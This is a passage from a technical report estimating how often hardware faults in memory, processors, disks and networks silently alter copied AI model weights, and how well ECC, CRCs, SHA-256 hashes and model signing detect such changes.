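Error-correcting codes can also miss addressing errors. If a faulty wire makes the memory fetch the wrong word, that word's check bits will still match its data. Cielo's memory had a separate parity check for addresses and commands, which caught errors at 72 percent of the rate at which the main code found uncorrectable data errors.

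### Measured escape rates

Only silent errors count toward e, because a corrected weight has its proper value again and a detected but uncorrected error normally stops the program, after which the operator can reload the model. (The uncontained errors on Delta are an exception, but they came from very few machines.)

This makes e hard to measure, because silent errors don't appear in logs. The share of logged errors that the hardware corrected is a poor substitute, because one bad cell can add thousands of corrected errors to a log, so a machine with more bad cells can appear better protected. That share was 99.991 percent on Hopper and 99.806 percent on Cielo, even though Cielo's code could correct the failure of a chip and Hopper's could only detect it. Cielo also had a third of Hopper's rate of uncorrected errors.

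Sridharan and colleagues found a way to estimate what SEC-DED would miss. Cielo's chipkill code recorded which bits it corrected, so they could count the faults that had put more than two wrong bits in one SEC-DED word. The results varied about a hundredfold between memory vendors:

| Vendor | Faults SEC-DED could miss, FIT per chip | On a machine the size of Cielo |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7 | one every 0.8 days |
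| B | 1.8 | one every 9.5 days |
| C | 0.2 | one every 85 days |

These faults did not actually corrupt Cielo's data, because chipkill corrected them. The figures show what would have happened with the weaker code.

Dividing each rate by the total fault rate gives a value of e. Cielo's average was 40 FIT per chip, which gives 4.5 percent for vendor B and 0.5 percent for vendor C. Three kinds of transient fault alone came to 52.6 FIT for vendor A, so its total must have been above average and its share was at most 41 percent. Altitude may explain much of that. Vendor A's chips had 14.65 FIT of transient whole-bank faults at Los Alamos, about 7,300 feet up, and none in Oakland, near sea level.

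Sridharan and colleagues assumed that SEC-DED misses every error of more than two bits, although it detects many of them. If the errors are random, Buch's formula gives 28.5 percent as the fraction that goes undetected. Using that fraction lowers the shares to at most 12 percent for vendor A, about 1.3 percent for B and 0.14 percent for C.

The true shares for a saved model could be much lower. Saving it requires reading every word, so a fault that damages ten words gives the hardware ten chances to detect it. If each word had an independent 28.5 percent chance of passing, all ten would pass less than four times in a million. But the chances may not be independent. Whether a word passes depends on which positions are wrong, so a fault that flips the same three positions in every word will be caught either in every word or in none.

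### A range for e

The table compares estimates of e for different kinds of protection. e is a fraction of separate faults, to match the DDR4 fault rate chosen for r.

| Protection | Estimated e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED, independent flips | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | calculation for triple flips |
| SEC-DED, real faults | 0.001 to 0.1 | Cielo's faults, with 28.5 percent escaping |
| Chipkill | about 0.0005 | 24 percent of faults, divided by 42, with 8 percent silent |
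| HBM4 with a cyclic redundancy check | up to 0.00002 | 0.002 percent missed, even if every fault reached the check |

A reasonable overall range for e, the fraction of memory faults that are silent, is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, with 10⁻³ as a working value. Anyone arguing that memory errors are negligible should use 10⁻¹, especially for GPUs with SEC-DED. At the DDR4 fault rate, the terabyte model has one fault every 20 months. One silent fault would then occur about every 1,700 years of running if e is 10⁻³, every 17 years if it is 10⁻¹, and every 170,000 years if it is 10⁻⁵.

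The evidence for this range is weak because none of the figures comes from counting silent errors in working memory. The SEC-DED estimate combines logs from a 2011–12 supercomputer with a formula for random errors. The chipkill estimate takes its fault rate from DDR4, its factor of 42 from the older DDR2, and its silent share from a theoretical bound. The HBM4 calculation assumes random errors and covers only data that passes through the check. An operator could measure e directly by regularly comparing the weights in memory with the master copy, excluding errors the hardware reported.

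The errors that escape also tend to be larger than the original flips. Any two valid SEC-DED words differ in at least four of their 72 bits, so an error must change at least four stored bits to go completely unnoticed. Some of those may be check bits, but the others can fall in several of the eight weights that share the word. SEC-DED always repairs a single-bit change to one weight, which is the simplest kind of mutation.

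## Subtracting what checksums and hashes catch

Error-correcting memory checks 64 bits at a time, and only while the data are in memory. A checksum can cover a whole file wherever it is stored or sent. An operator calculates the checksum while the file is still good, calculates it again from the copy, and compares the two values. If they differ, the operator discards the copy and makes another. In the formula for U, discarding bad copies reduces k, the fraction of changes that pass to the next copy.

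### From simple sums to SHA-256

The simplest checksum is the sum of the values. For three weights of 65, 66 and 67, it is 198. If the 65 becomes 64, the sum drops to 197, which reveals the change. But if the first two weights swap places, the sum is still 198, so the checksum misses the error.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects the swap because it treats the data as one long number, divides it, and keeps the remainder. The three weights written in a row make 656,667, which leaves a remainder of 74 when divided by 97. After the swap they make 666,567, which leaves 80. Real CRCs use a much larger divisor and binary arithmetic without carries.

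CRC-32, the common 32-bit version, has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion, so a randomly garbled file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of keeping the same CRC-32. The code always detects damage confined to 32 consecutive bits, including a single flipped bit.

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash, a long checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. It has 256 bits, so the chance of an accidental match is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. It also protects against tampering, unlike CRC-32, which an attacker can easily restore to its original value by adjusting a few other bytes.

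For accidental errors, the difference between CRC-32 and SHA-256 hardly matters. The worked estimate for defective cores implied that about one copy in 10,000 comes out damaged. CRC-32 would miss the damage in about one copy in 43 trillion, and SHA-256 in about one in 10⁸¹. If a faulty script skipped the check once in every million copies, one copy in 10 billion would be damaged and unchecked, over 4,000 times as many as CRC-32 would miss. Changing to SHA-256 would not help with those copies. People, software and processors all fail far more often than once in 2²⁵⁶ times, so SHA-256's miss rate is never what limits the reliability of the check.

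### From the disk to the accelerator

Suppose an operator moves the terabyte model from a storage server to the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that will run it. The storage software reads the file from disk in blocks. The network software splits it into packets, which pass through several switches to another server. That server reassembles the file, perhaps converts the weights to another number format, and sends them over an internal link to the accelerators' memory.

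| Stage | Usual check | Where errors can get in unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | the drive's own error-correcting code, often plus a checksum for each block | writes that never reach the disk |
| Storage server | error-correcting memory | while software copies and repackages the data |
| Network | a CRC on each link, plus a weak 16-bit sum from sender to receiver | inside the switches |
| Receiving server | error-correcting memory, plus a file hash if the operator runs one | decompression or conversion after the hash |
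| Link to the accelerator | a CRC on the link | buffers at either end |
| Accelerator memory | error-correcting memory | from loading until the next reload |

Most of these checks cover a single stage. A switch, for example, checks a packet's CRC on arrival, holds the packet in memory, and calculates a new CRC for the next link. If a bit flips inside the switch, the new CRC will match the damaged packet. *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) points out that the CRC therefore doesn't protect the data from end to end.

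### How often disks corrupt data

The largest count comes from *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues. They studied 1.53 million disks in Network Appliance storage systems over 41 months, starting in January 2004. The systems stored a checksum with every 4-kilobyte block and verified it whenever they read the block.

About 400,000 checks failed, on 3,855 disks. The failures affected 0.86 percent of "nearline" disks, the cheaper type, and 0.065 percent of enterprise disks. As with memory errors, a few bad devices account for most of the total. The affected disks had an average of 104 failures each but a median of three, and one disk had 33,000. The damaged blocks were often next to each other.

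The systems could usually repair a bad block from the other disks in its group. But about 8 percent of the failures were found only while a system was rebuilding a lost disk and needed those blocks to do so.

Block checksums can't detect a lost write, where the drive reports saving a block that it never saved. The old block and its old checksum stay in place and still match. In a weights file, this could leave a piece of an earlier file in the middle of the model. The systems detected such errors by also storing which file each block belonged to and where in that file it went. A hash of the whole file would detect them too.

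StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007) describes a test in which engineers at the physics laboratory CERN wrote a 2-gigabyte file to more than 3,000 machines every two hours for five weeks and read it back each time. They found 500 errors on 100 machines. If every machine completed every round, they wrote about 2,500 terabytes, with one error for every 5 terabytes.

At that rate, one in five copies of the terabyte model would have an error, compared with one wrong value per 1,700 copies in the estimate for defective cores. But about 80 percent of the errors were damaged 64-kilobyte regions, which the engineers traced to a bug in the disks' firmware and fixed by updating 3,000 drives. The remaining errors come to one per 25 terabytes, half of them single flipped bits and half damaged 512-byte sectors.

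These disks are about two decades old, so the rates may not apply to current drives. But the errors show why an unchecked copy is risky even if the memory and processors work perfectly. A single 64-kilobyte error would replace about 65,000 of the example model's weights.

### Corruption that outlasts the faulty switch

*How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a network failure at Twitter. A switch was corrupting packets, and the receiving machines rejected most of them. The engineers hypothesized that a few damaged packets happened to pass both the CRC check on the link and the weaker checksum from sender to receiver. One of these packets put corrupt data into a cache, so the errors continued after the switch was replaced, until the engineers cleared the cache. Jones later added that an operating system bug had also played a part.

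An older case from MIT was worse because the same files repeatedly passed through a faulty machine. Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* describes several local networks connected by gateway computers. Programmers assumed that the network was reliable because each packet had a checksum for every hop between gateways, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it moved between buffers.

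People repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through this gateway, and some of the files became corrupted. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand. At the same rate, a terabyte model would pick up about a million swaps in a single pass, and more with every further pass if each new copy came from the previous one.

### The end-to-end principle

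Saltzer and colleagues used the example to argue that only the programs at the two ends of a transfer can guarantee that it worked. In their "careful file transfer", the sender stores a checksum with the file. After the receiver has written the file to disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and returns the value to the sender. The transfer counts as complete only if the two values match, and otherwise the sender tries again.

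This final comparison covers the disks, the memory, the network and the software in between, including faults nobody anticipated. Checks at the individual stages are then useful mainly for speed. If CERN's errors had occurred independently, about 18 percent of one-terabyte transfers and 86 percent of ten-terabyte transfers would have failed the final comparison. Checking smaller pieces along the way lets the software resend one piece instead of the whole file.

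When a model is about to run, its transfer ends in the accelerator's memory, so checking the file on the receiving server's disk misses the last two stages. A complete check would read the weights back from the accelerator and hash them there or on another machine. If the loading software converts the weights to a different format, their hash will no longer match the file's, so the operator also needs a reference hash for the converted version.

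### What storage services and model repositories check

AWS's *Checking object integrity in Amazon S3* explains that when a customer uploads a file to Amazon's storage service S3, the customer's software calculates a checksum and sends it with the file. S3 calculates its own and stores the file only if the two match. The default is a 64-bit CRC, which would miss about one in 18 billion billion randomly corrupted files. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026) announced an increase to ten available methods, including SHA-256. Customers can also ask for the stored checksum when they download a file, or have S3 recalculate the checksums of files already in storage.

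The protection is weaker with customer software from before December 2024. AWS notes that S3 still calculates a checksum for these uploads, but only from the data that arrive. If the upload damaged the file, the stored checksum will match the damaged version, and the customer will detect the damage only by comparing that checksum with one calculated from the original.

Software can also calculate a checksum for a whole file without rereading it. NVIDIA's storage software AIStore keeps a CRC for each chunk of a large file and in some cases combines them into one CRC for the whole file. This saves time, but the combined CRC is not an independent check, because any mistake in the chunk CRCs carries over into it.

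Model repositories also publish checksums. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a tool for downloading models from the company's public repository. The tool's "hf cache verify" command compares downloaded files with the repository's checksums, but it protects only users who run it.

A published checksum gives little protection against an attacker who can replace it along with the file. Signatures address this problem. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced software for signing models of any size or format. NVIDIA uses the resulting standard for models in its NGC catalog. The software lists the model's files with a hash for each, then signs the list with a secret key. To verify a model, it first checks the signature and then recalculates the hashes (*model-signing 1.1.1*). Anyone who changed a weight and updated the file's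 hash would still need the key to produce a valid signature.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reports that Google's model repository Kaggle is adopting it too. But a signature shows only that the files have not changed since they were signed. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so if an earlier format conversion introduced an error, the signature would still be valid.

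### How checks fail

The same limitation applies to every hash. If a defective core writes 131 instead of 130 and the software then hashes the file, the hash will match the wrong value. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason why checksums often fail to detect processor errors. In chain copying, if the software calculates a new hash for each copy, that hash can detect errors in the transfer but not weights that had already changed in the running copy.

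Checking the stored file also doesn't verify the copy in memory. Some software reads a file once to hash it and again to load it, so an error in the second read would go unnoticed. Later memory faults would also go unnoticed unless the operator hashes the weights again in memory.

The reference hash can change by accident, without an attacker. When a program saves a new version of a file, the storage system normally replaces the old checksum with a new one. So if a script mistakenly saved a damaged running copy over the master, the damaged file would pass every later check. To prevent this, the operator must keep the original hash somewhere the script cannot write to.

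Detecting a mismatch is useless if nobody acts on it, which is what happened with the uncontained GPU errors on Delta. Automatic retries can also hide a failing machine, because the transfers eventually succeed. Saltzer and colleagues suggested treating two or more failures on the same transfer as a sign that something needs repair.

An automatic repair can make an error permanent. The disks that Bairavasundaram and colleagues studied stored parity, extra data for rebuilding lost blocks. If the parity didn't match the data but every block had a valid checksum, the system treated the data as correct and recalculated the parity. After a lost write, the data could be wrong, and recalculating the parity would erase the evidence of the error.

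### Wrong checksums for good data at Alibaba

The core that calculates the checksum can also be defective. A storage application at Alibaba kept reporting that customers' data did not match their checksums. After weeks of debugging, engineers traced the problem to a single processor. One of the instructions it used to calculate checksums sometimes gave the wrong result.

The data were fine, but the software treated them as corrupt and kept repeating its requests, which slowed the service. The rate of six errors an hour used to estimate c also comes from an Alibaba service that, according to Wang and colleagues, was falsely reporting invalid data, so the rate may reflect wrong checksums more than wrong data.

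Another Alibaba application had the same symptom for a different reason. One thread wrote data and their checksum to a shared buffer for a second thread to read. The processor failed to keep its caches consistent, so the second thread sometimes read a mixture of old and new contents, and the checksum didn't match.

False alarms like these waste time but do not cause inherited changes. A damaged file would pass only if a faulty calculation happened to produce the expected value, which is practically impossible with SHA-256. A wrong reference hash is a greater danger, because every good copy would then fail the check, and an operator tired of the alarms might turn the check off.

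Recalculating the checksum on another core may not help. Of the ten faulty processors that Wang and colleagues describe individually, two miscalculated checksums, and all 16 cores were defective in each. CRC software also relies heavily on vector instructions, which are among the most vulnerable features of a processor.

### The core at Google that undid its own mistakes

Govindaraju reported that a core at Google made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard method of encryption. In the description quoted by *Unreliability At Scale*, the mistake was "self-inverting" because encrypting and then decrypting data on that core returned the original. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

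A simplified cipher shows how this can happen. Suppose encryption should add 5 to each number and decryption should subtract 5, but the defective core adds and subtracts 6. It encrypts 65 as 71 and decrypts 71 as 65, so the error cancels out. A working core decrypts 71 as 66. AES mixes the bits much more thoroughly, which is why the result was gibberish and not a slightly different number.

An operator who tested that core by encrypting and decrypting a file on it would have found nothing wrong. If the operator had used it to encrypt a master copy and then deleted the original, no other core could have read the file. Replacing the processor, the normal response to a defect, would have made the model unrecoverable. A hash of the encrypted file would still have matched, because the file never changed after encryption. A hash of the original weights would have revealed the problem, but only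 if someone had decrypted the file on a different core and compared the result with that hash.

Google's *Silent Data Corruption* recommends encrypting on one processor and decrypting on another. It also advises keeping replicas of critical data and calculating their checksums on different machines. If one processor in a thousand is defective, two chosen at random will both be defective about one time in a million, and they would also need to make the same mistake for an error to go undetected. The risk is higher if both come from the same batch, because a whole batch can share a weakness.

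Screening the checking machines beforehand reduces the risk but does not remove it. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) added new checks to existing test programs and found 39 percent more defective servers in tests on over 3,000 servers. Rechecking the work as it happens also misses some errors. *Orthrus* (2025) recalculates results on separate cores, and it detected 87 percent of deliberately injected errors with one checking core and 96 percent with four.

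### Judging whether k is small

These failures suggest a short procedure for anyone who wants to claim a small k for a real deployment:

1. Find out which file each new copy comes from. Changes in running copies don't matter if every copy comes from the master.
2. Find out when someone calculated the reference hash. It should date from the finished model, and two different machines should have produced the same value.
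3. Identify the last point at which the software compares hashes. Anything after it, such as a format conversion or loading into the accelerator, is unprotected.
4. Check that the machine that writes a copy is not the only one that verifies it.
5. Check that the program that writes the file cannot also replace the reference hash.
6. Find out what happens after a mismatch. The software should block the copy and alert someone, and a good replica should be available.

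The answers to the first two questions make the most difference:

| How the operator makes new copies | k for changes in the running copy |
|---|---|
| from the master | 0 |
| from the running copy, with no check | 1 |
| from the running copy, with a new hash each time | 1 |
| from the running copy, compared with the original hash | the share of changed copies that avoid or survive the check |

In the last case, k can be estimated as

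k ≈ 1 − (share of copies checked × share of mismatches blocked).

If the software checks 99 percent of copies and blocks 99 percent of those that fail, then k, the fraction of corrupted copies that get through, is about 0.02. The type of checksum barely changes this figure.

An operator can measure k by flipping bits in test copies and counting how many get through. If the system blocks all of 1,000 damaged copies, k is probably below 0.003, since at a higher value there would have been a more than 95 percent chance of at least one getting through. Showing this way that k is below one in a million would take about three million test copies. The operator should also flip bits at different stages, because damaging only the stored file doesn't test whether the system catches errors in the accelerator's memory.

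## Working out the rate per copy

Every term in the formula U = (r × B × T × e + c) × k now has at least a rough value, so the arithmetic for the terabyte model is short. It is harder to choose k, which depends on how the operator makes copies.

### From raw flips to silent changes

The model has 8 × 10¹² bits. Without error correction, the number of flips a day depends on the choice of memory rate:

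one error per 256 megabytes per month, the figure usually credited to IBM: 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 8 × 10¹² = 120 a day

the upper bound from Ask.com's servers: 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 8 × 10¹² ≈ 0.1 a day

faults in DDR4 memory: 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 8 × 10¹² = 0.0016 a day

The DDR4 rate works out at one fault every 625 days. If a copy runs for 30 days and one fault in a thousand escapes the error-correcting memory, then

0.0016 × 30 = 0.048 faults

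0.048 × 10⁻³ = 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ silent changes.

Defective cores write another 6 × 10⁻⁴ wrong values into each copy, bringing the total to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about one wrong value for every 1,500 copies. Processors account for 93 percent of the wrong values.

The 10⁻³ share doesn't apply to the 256-megabyte figure, so it would be a mistake to combine them and get 120 × 30 × 10⁻³ = 3.6 silent changes a month. The 10⁻³ is a share of faults, many of which damage several bits at once, whereas the older figure mostly counts single flips, which error-correcting memory repairs. The share of single, independent flips that escapes is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so even 120 a day would leave practically no silent changes.

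### Checking the inputs against AI chips

The memory estimate rests on DDR4, not on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. *RangeGuard* (2026) attributes 72 of the interruptions in Meta's 54 days of Llama 3 training to uncorrectable errors in this kind of memory. The 16,384 GPUs had 80 gigabytes each, so the rate was

72 ÷ (16,384 × 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits × 54 days) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit-day.

For the terabyte model, that is one uncorrectable error every 2.7 years. The hardware reported these errors, so they aren't silent. But if errors of this size are random, SEC-DED codes miss 28.5 percent of them, or about 0.4 silent errors for each one reported. The model would then have about 0.012 silent changes a month, 250 times the working estimate and 20 times the contribution from defective cores. This is pessimistic, because the bits that fail together are not random and the hardware has many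 chances to detect a large fault while saving the model. Still, memory could cause more silent changes than processors on AI chips.

The processor estimate may also be too high. It assumed that a defective processor makes six errors an hour, based on one case at Alibaba. Mitra and colleagues ran a large number of tests on processors already known to corrupt data and found a median of 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. If one processor in a thousand is defective, an hour of copying would produce

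0.001 × 0.00082 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ incorrect outputs,

about 700 times fewer than the working value of c. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since one incorrect output can contain many wrong values.

Both results still fall within the overall range for U, which runs from about 10⁻⁶ silent changes per copy per month with the lowest values (e = 10⁻⁵ and c = 6 × 10⁻⁷) to about 0.9 with the highest (r = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, e = 0.1 and c = 0.6).

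### Reloading from a hashed master

A company that serves a model to customers normally keeps one file and loads it onto many machines. Reloading erases any changes to the weights in memory, so k and U are both 0. This would be true even with 120 flips a day and no error correction.

The master file can still change. Suppose the operator moves it to new disks every five years. At the rate CERN measured after fixing its disks' firmware, one error per 25 terabytes, 4 percent of moves damage the file. If 2 percent of damaged files get past the hash check, one move in 1,250 leaves the master damaged, which happens about once every 6,000 years.

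Even then, the next check against the same hash would probably reveal the damage, and the operator could restore the file from a replica. The change would last only if later checks also failed to detect it, the replicas were lost, or someone replaced the reference hash.

### Copying in a chain without checks

Now suppose that each copy runs for a month, writes its weights from memory to a new file, and shuts down. The next copy loads that file, and nobody keeps the original. Here k is 1.

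If the software hashes each new file and checks it on arrival, U is 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per round, because the hash detects only damage that occurs between hashing and the check. If the software checks nothing, the disks add about 0.04 errors per round at CERN's later rate, about 60 times as many as memory and processors combined.

That disk rate is uncertain. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes CERN's study as covering 97 petabytes written over six months, with 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ of the data corrupted. That rate would damage about 1,200 weights in each copy of the model. StorageMojo's account, the source of the 25-terabyte figure, describes a five-week test with far less data. It implies about 10,000 damaged weights per copy before the firmware fix and about ten after it.

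Changes in a chain add up, because nothing removes them. A later flip could undo an earlier one only by hitting the same bit out of 8 trillion. After n rounds, the expected number of changes is simply n × U. Ten years of monthly copying gives

120 × 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.08 changes with checked transfers

120 × 0.041 ≈ 4.9 with no checks at all.

A lineage with checked transfers has about a 1.8 percent chance of having changed after ten years, or 120 rounds. The chance of any damage in one round is 10⁻⁴ from processors plus 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ from memory. The ten-year chance is lower than 8 percent because a defective core writes about six wrong values at a time, so the errors are concentrated in fewer lineages.

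### Copying in a chain with the original hash

A hash calculated once from the finished model, and kept where the copying software can't overwrite it, changes the result. If 2 percent of changed copies escape the check, then

U = 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The larger benefit is that changes no longer add up. A damaged copy that gets through this month faces the same hash next month, so to last three rounds it must escape three times, which happens 8 times in a million. However long the chain gets, the average copy has

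6.5 × 10⁻⁴ × (0.02 + 0.02² + 0.02³ + …) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ changes.

This holds only if the check fails at random. Suppose instead that 2 percent of the lineages run a broken script that never compares the hashes. Those lineages are unchecked chains, and after ten years the average across all lineages is 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016 changes, over a hundred times higher than with random failures, even though k is still 0.02. An operator who measures k should also find out whether the check fails on the same machines every time.

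A hash also can't repair a damaged file. It shows that the file has changed but not which weight, so the operator needs an undamaged copy to go back to. A large population will nearly always contain one, but with a single chain and no backups, the operator would have to stop or continue with the damage.

### Copies that keep learning

If a copy adjusts its weights as it works, its file stops matching the original hash after the first update. A new hash can detect later changes to the new weights, but not errors the processors made while calculating them.

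The error rate for this case comes from training. Suppose a copy learns continuously on 16 GPUs, just enough to hold a terabyte of weights and leave room for small updates. It would use about 11,700 GPU-hours a month. Lei and colleagues found one incident of silent corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, so the copy would have about 0.006 incidents a month, or one every 14 years. Adjusting all trillion weights would take many more GPUs and raise the rate in proportion.

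Mitra and colleagues provide a second estimate. They inserted checks into thousands of training jobs on AI chips known to be defective. The checks covered 1 percent of the running time and found a median of 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours. If one chip in a thousand is defective, the 16 GPUs would produce about 0.011 incorrect outputs a month. The two estimates agree within a factor of two. However, one incident can alter many weights.

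Without an earlier hash, the best check is to repeat the calculation, as Google did with suspicious steps while training *Gemini 2.5*. Google's software compared checksums from each chip and identified a faulty chip within a few minutes. In earlier training runs, finding one could take many hours.

The weakness is deciding which steps look suspicious. *TrainSDC* describes experiments on two models with about 130 million weights each, in which software corrupted 100,000 values in 1 percent of the training steps. A language model weighs earlier words by calculating a "query" and a "key" for each word and comparing them. Errors in the queries and keys barely disturbed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in several other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps in the loss, which later training mostly undid. Watching the loss therefore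 tends to catch the errors that would have faded anyway. The proposed remedy is to calculate all the queries and keys twice and compare short fingerprints of the results.

An operator with deterministic software could also repeat a whole period of training on different machines and compare the results. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared healthy machines this way with defective ones that a cloud provider had removed from service.

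A different approach is to test behavior. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* discusses a future in which AIs enforce a constitution, and suggests reloading the original AI to check whether its successors still hold to their original goals as their weights change. The original can be loaded from a hashed master, so hardware errors don't build up in it. But this test would detect only changes that affect the tested behavior, and it would not distinguish a hardware error from something the successor had learned.

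### Context, memory files and tuned weights

State needs a separate estimate because it is smaller than the weights and lasts for different lengths of time.

Cached context usually lasts minutes or hours. If a conversation fills 10 gigabytes (8 × 10¹⁰ bits) for an hour, the expected number of silent memory changes is

2 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 8 × 10¹⁰ × (1 ÷ 24) × 10⁻³ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Defective processors will damage the cache more often than memory does, because processors calculate everything in it. Either way, the damage ends when the software clears the cache.

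Some cached context lasts longer and affects more people. Many services begin every conversation with the same instructions, and the serving software vLLM can calculate the cached values for those instructions once and reuse them for everyone. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) point out in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* that GPU memory holds only one copy of these values and that nothing checks it. The software normally won't clear the values while requests keep using them.

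Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in this shared cache while running Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In programming tasks, flipping the highest fraction bit of a value changed 13 percent of the answers that had been correct, and 2.3 percent of the changed answers became wrong. In trivia questions, it changed 0.5 percent of the correct answers, but 59 percent of those became wrong. In both cases, about 3 in 1,000 correct answers became wrong, compared with 38 in 1,000 for harder multiple-choice questions. The wrong answers looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached values instead of the answers.

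They were concerned about an attacker who flips bits deliberately. An accidental flip would do the same harm but should be rare. A 1-gigabyte shared cache kept for a month would have about 5 × 10⁻⁸ silent memory changes.

Memory files can last for months, and later copies may load them. Suppose an assistant keeps 10 megabytes of notes and rewrites the whole file every day for a year. The file is 100,000 times smaller than the model, so if the risk from defective cores shrinks in proportion, the expected number of wrong values is

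6 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 365 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶.

This is hundreds of times higher than the figure for silent memory faults, about 6 × 10⁻⁹, because every rewrite exposes the notes to the processor again. Disks without checksums would add about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at CERN's later rate. A single flip in a text file can turn the character 1 into a 5, which could change a spending limit in the notes from 100 dollars to 500. Most other flips would only produce a typo.

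Individually tuned weights are small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to one user or task. One gigabyte of them, rewritten daily for a year, would collect about 2 × 10⁻⁴ wrong values from defective cores and 6 × 10⁻⁷ from memory. Unchecked disks would add about 0.015. These figures cover only storage and copying, and exclude errors in the tuning calculations, which occur at the rate per GPU-hour already given for copies that keep learning.

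### The results as ranges

The table shows the expected number of changes for each case.

| What could change | Period | Low | Working value | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights reloaded from a hashed master | one month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights copied in a chain, transfers checked | one month | 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| Weights copied in a chain, nothing checked | one month | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 | 1.1 |
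| Weights copied in a chain, original hash | one month | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| Weights that keep learning (incidents) | one month | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Cached context, 10 gigabytes (memory only) | one hour | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Memory file, 10 megabytes, disks checked | one year | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| Tuned weights, 1 gigabyte, disks checked | one year | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 |

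The row for a chain with no checks uses three disk rates. The low value comes from the 0.065 percent of enterprise disks that had checksum failures over 41 months, and the high value comes from CERN's disks before the firmware fix. Every value in the row with the original hash assumes that 2 percent of changed copies escape the check.

The range for learning is narrower because it comes from counts of corruption in real training rather than from multiplying several uncertain inputs. Its low value uses ByteDance's rate after engineers had removed many of the bad GPUs and assumes monitoring catches two-thirds of incidents in time. The range excludes later changes to the learned weights in memory or during copying.

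### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the result. The starting point is the chain with checked transfers, where U is 6.5 × 10⁻⁴.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting U |
|---|---|---|
| k, share of changes passed on | 0 to 1 | 0 to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| c, wrong values from processors | 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.6 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.6 |
| e, share of faults that are silent | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻³ |
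| r, memory faults per bit-day | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| T, time between copies | 1 day to 1 year | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cosmic rays | none to ten times as many | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The operator's copying method matters most, because it is the only input that can bring U to zero. The next most important input is c, which can change the result more than ten-thousandfold. Cosmic rays have little effect. Even if they caused every transient memory fault, moving the data center to a mountain with ten times as many neutrons would raise U by 25 percent, and shielding it completely would lower U by 3 percent.

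The order of importance after k assumes that c is near its working value. If Mitra and colleagues' lower error rate is more accurate, memory causes nearly all the changes, and e becomes the most important hardware input. The mountain would then raise U about fourfold. That is still small compared with the ten-thousandfold range in e, so a better measurement of silent errors would improve the estimate far more than a better count of neutrons.

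### A million copies

Some copy in a large fleet will almost always be damaged. A million running copies would have about 1,600 memory faults a day at the DDR4 rate. Most would be harmless or reported, but 1.6 a day would be silent, so the fleet would have an 80 percent chance of a new silent memory change each day.

With monthly reloads, about 24 copies would have such a change at any moment. Another 100 would have wrong values that a defective core wrote while making the copy. Although over a hundred copies would be corrupt, the lineage would be unchanged because the errors would not affect the master. The reloads would clear all the damage within a month.

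If the same million copies were separate chains, about 150 more of them would change every month. After ten years, roughly 18,000 would differ from the original and the other 982,000 would still match it bit for bit.

The damage could be much less evenly spread if the fleet had grown from one file by repeated doubling. Twenty monthly doublings produce about a million copies, each 20 rounds from the original. On average, about 3,000 of them (0.3 percent) would have changed. An error in the first doubling would reach half the fleet, while one in the last would reach a single copy. The chance of an error in the first doubling is only about 1 in 3,400, so most fleets would have fewer than 3,000 changed copies and a few would have hundreds of thousands.

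### Common mistakes

Four mistakes can throw off an estimate like this by several orders of magnitude.

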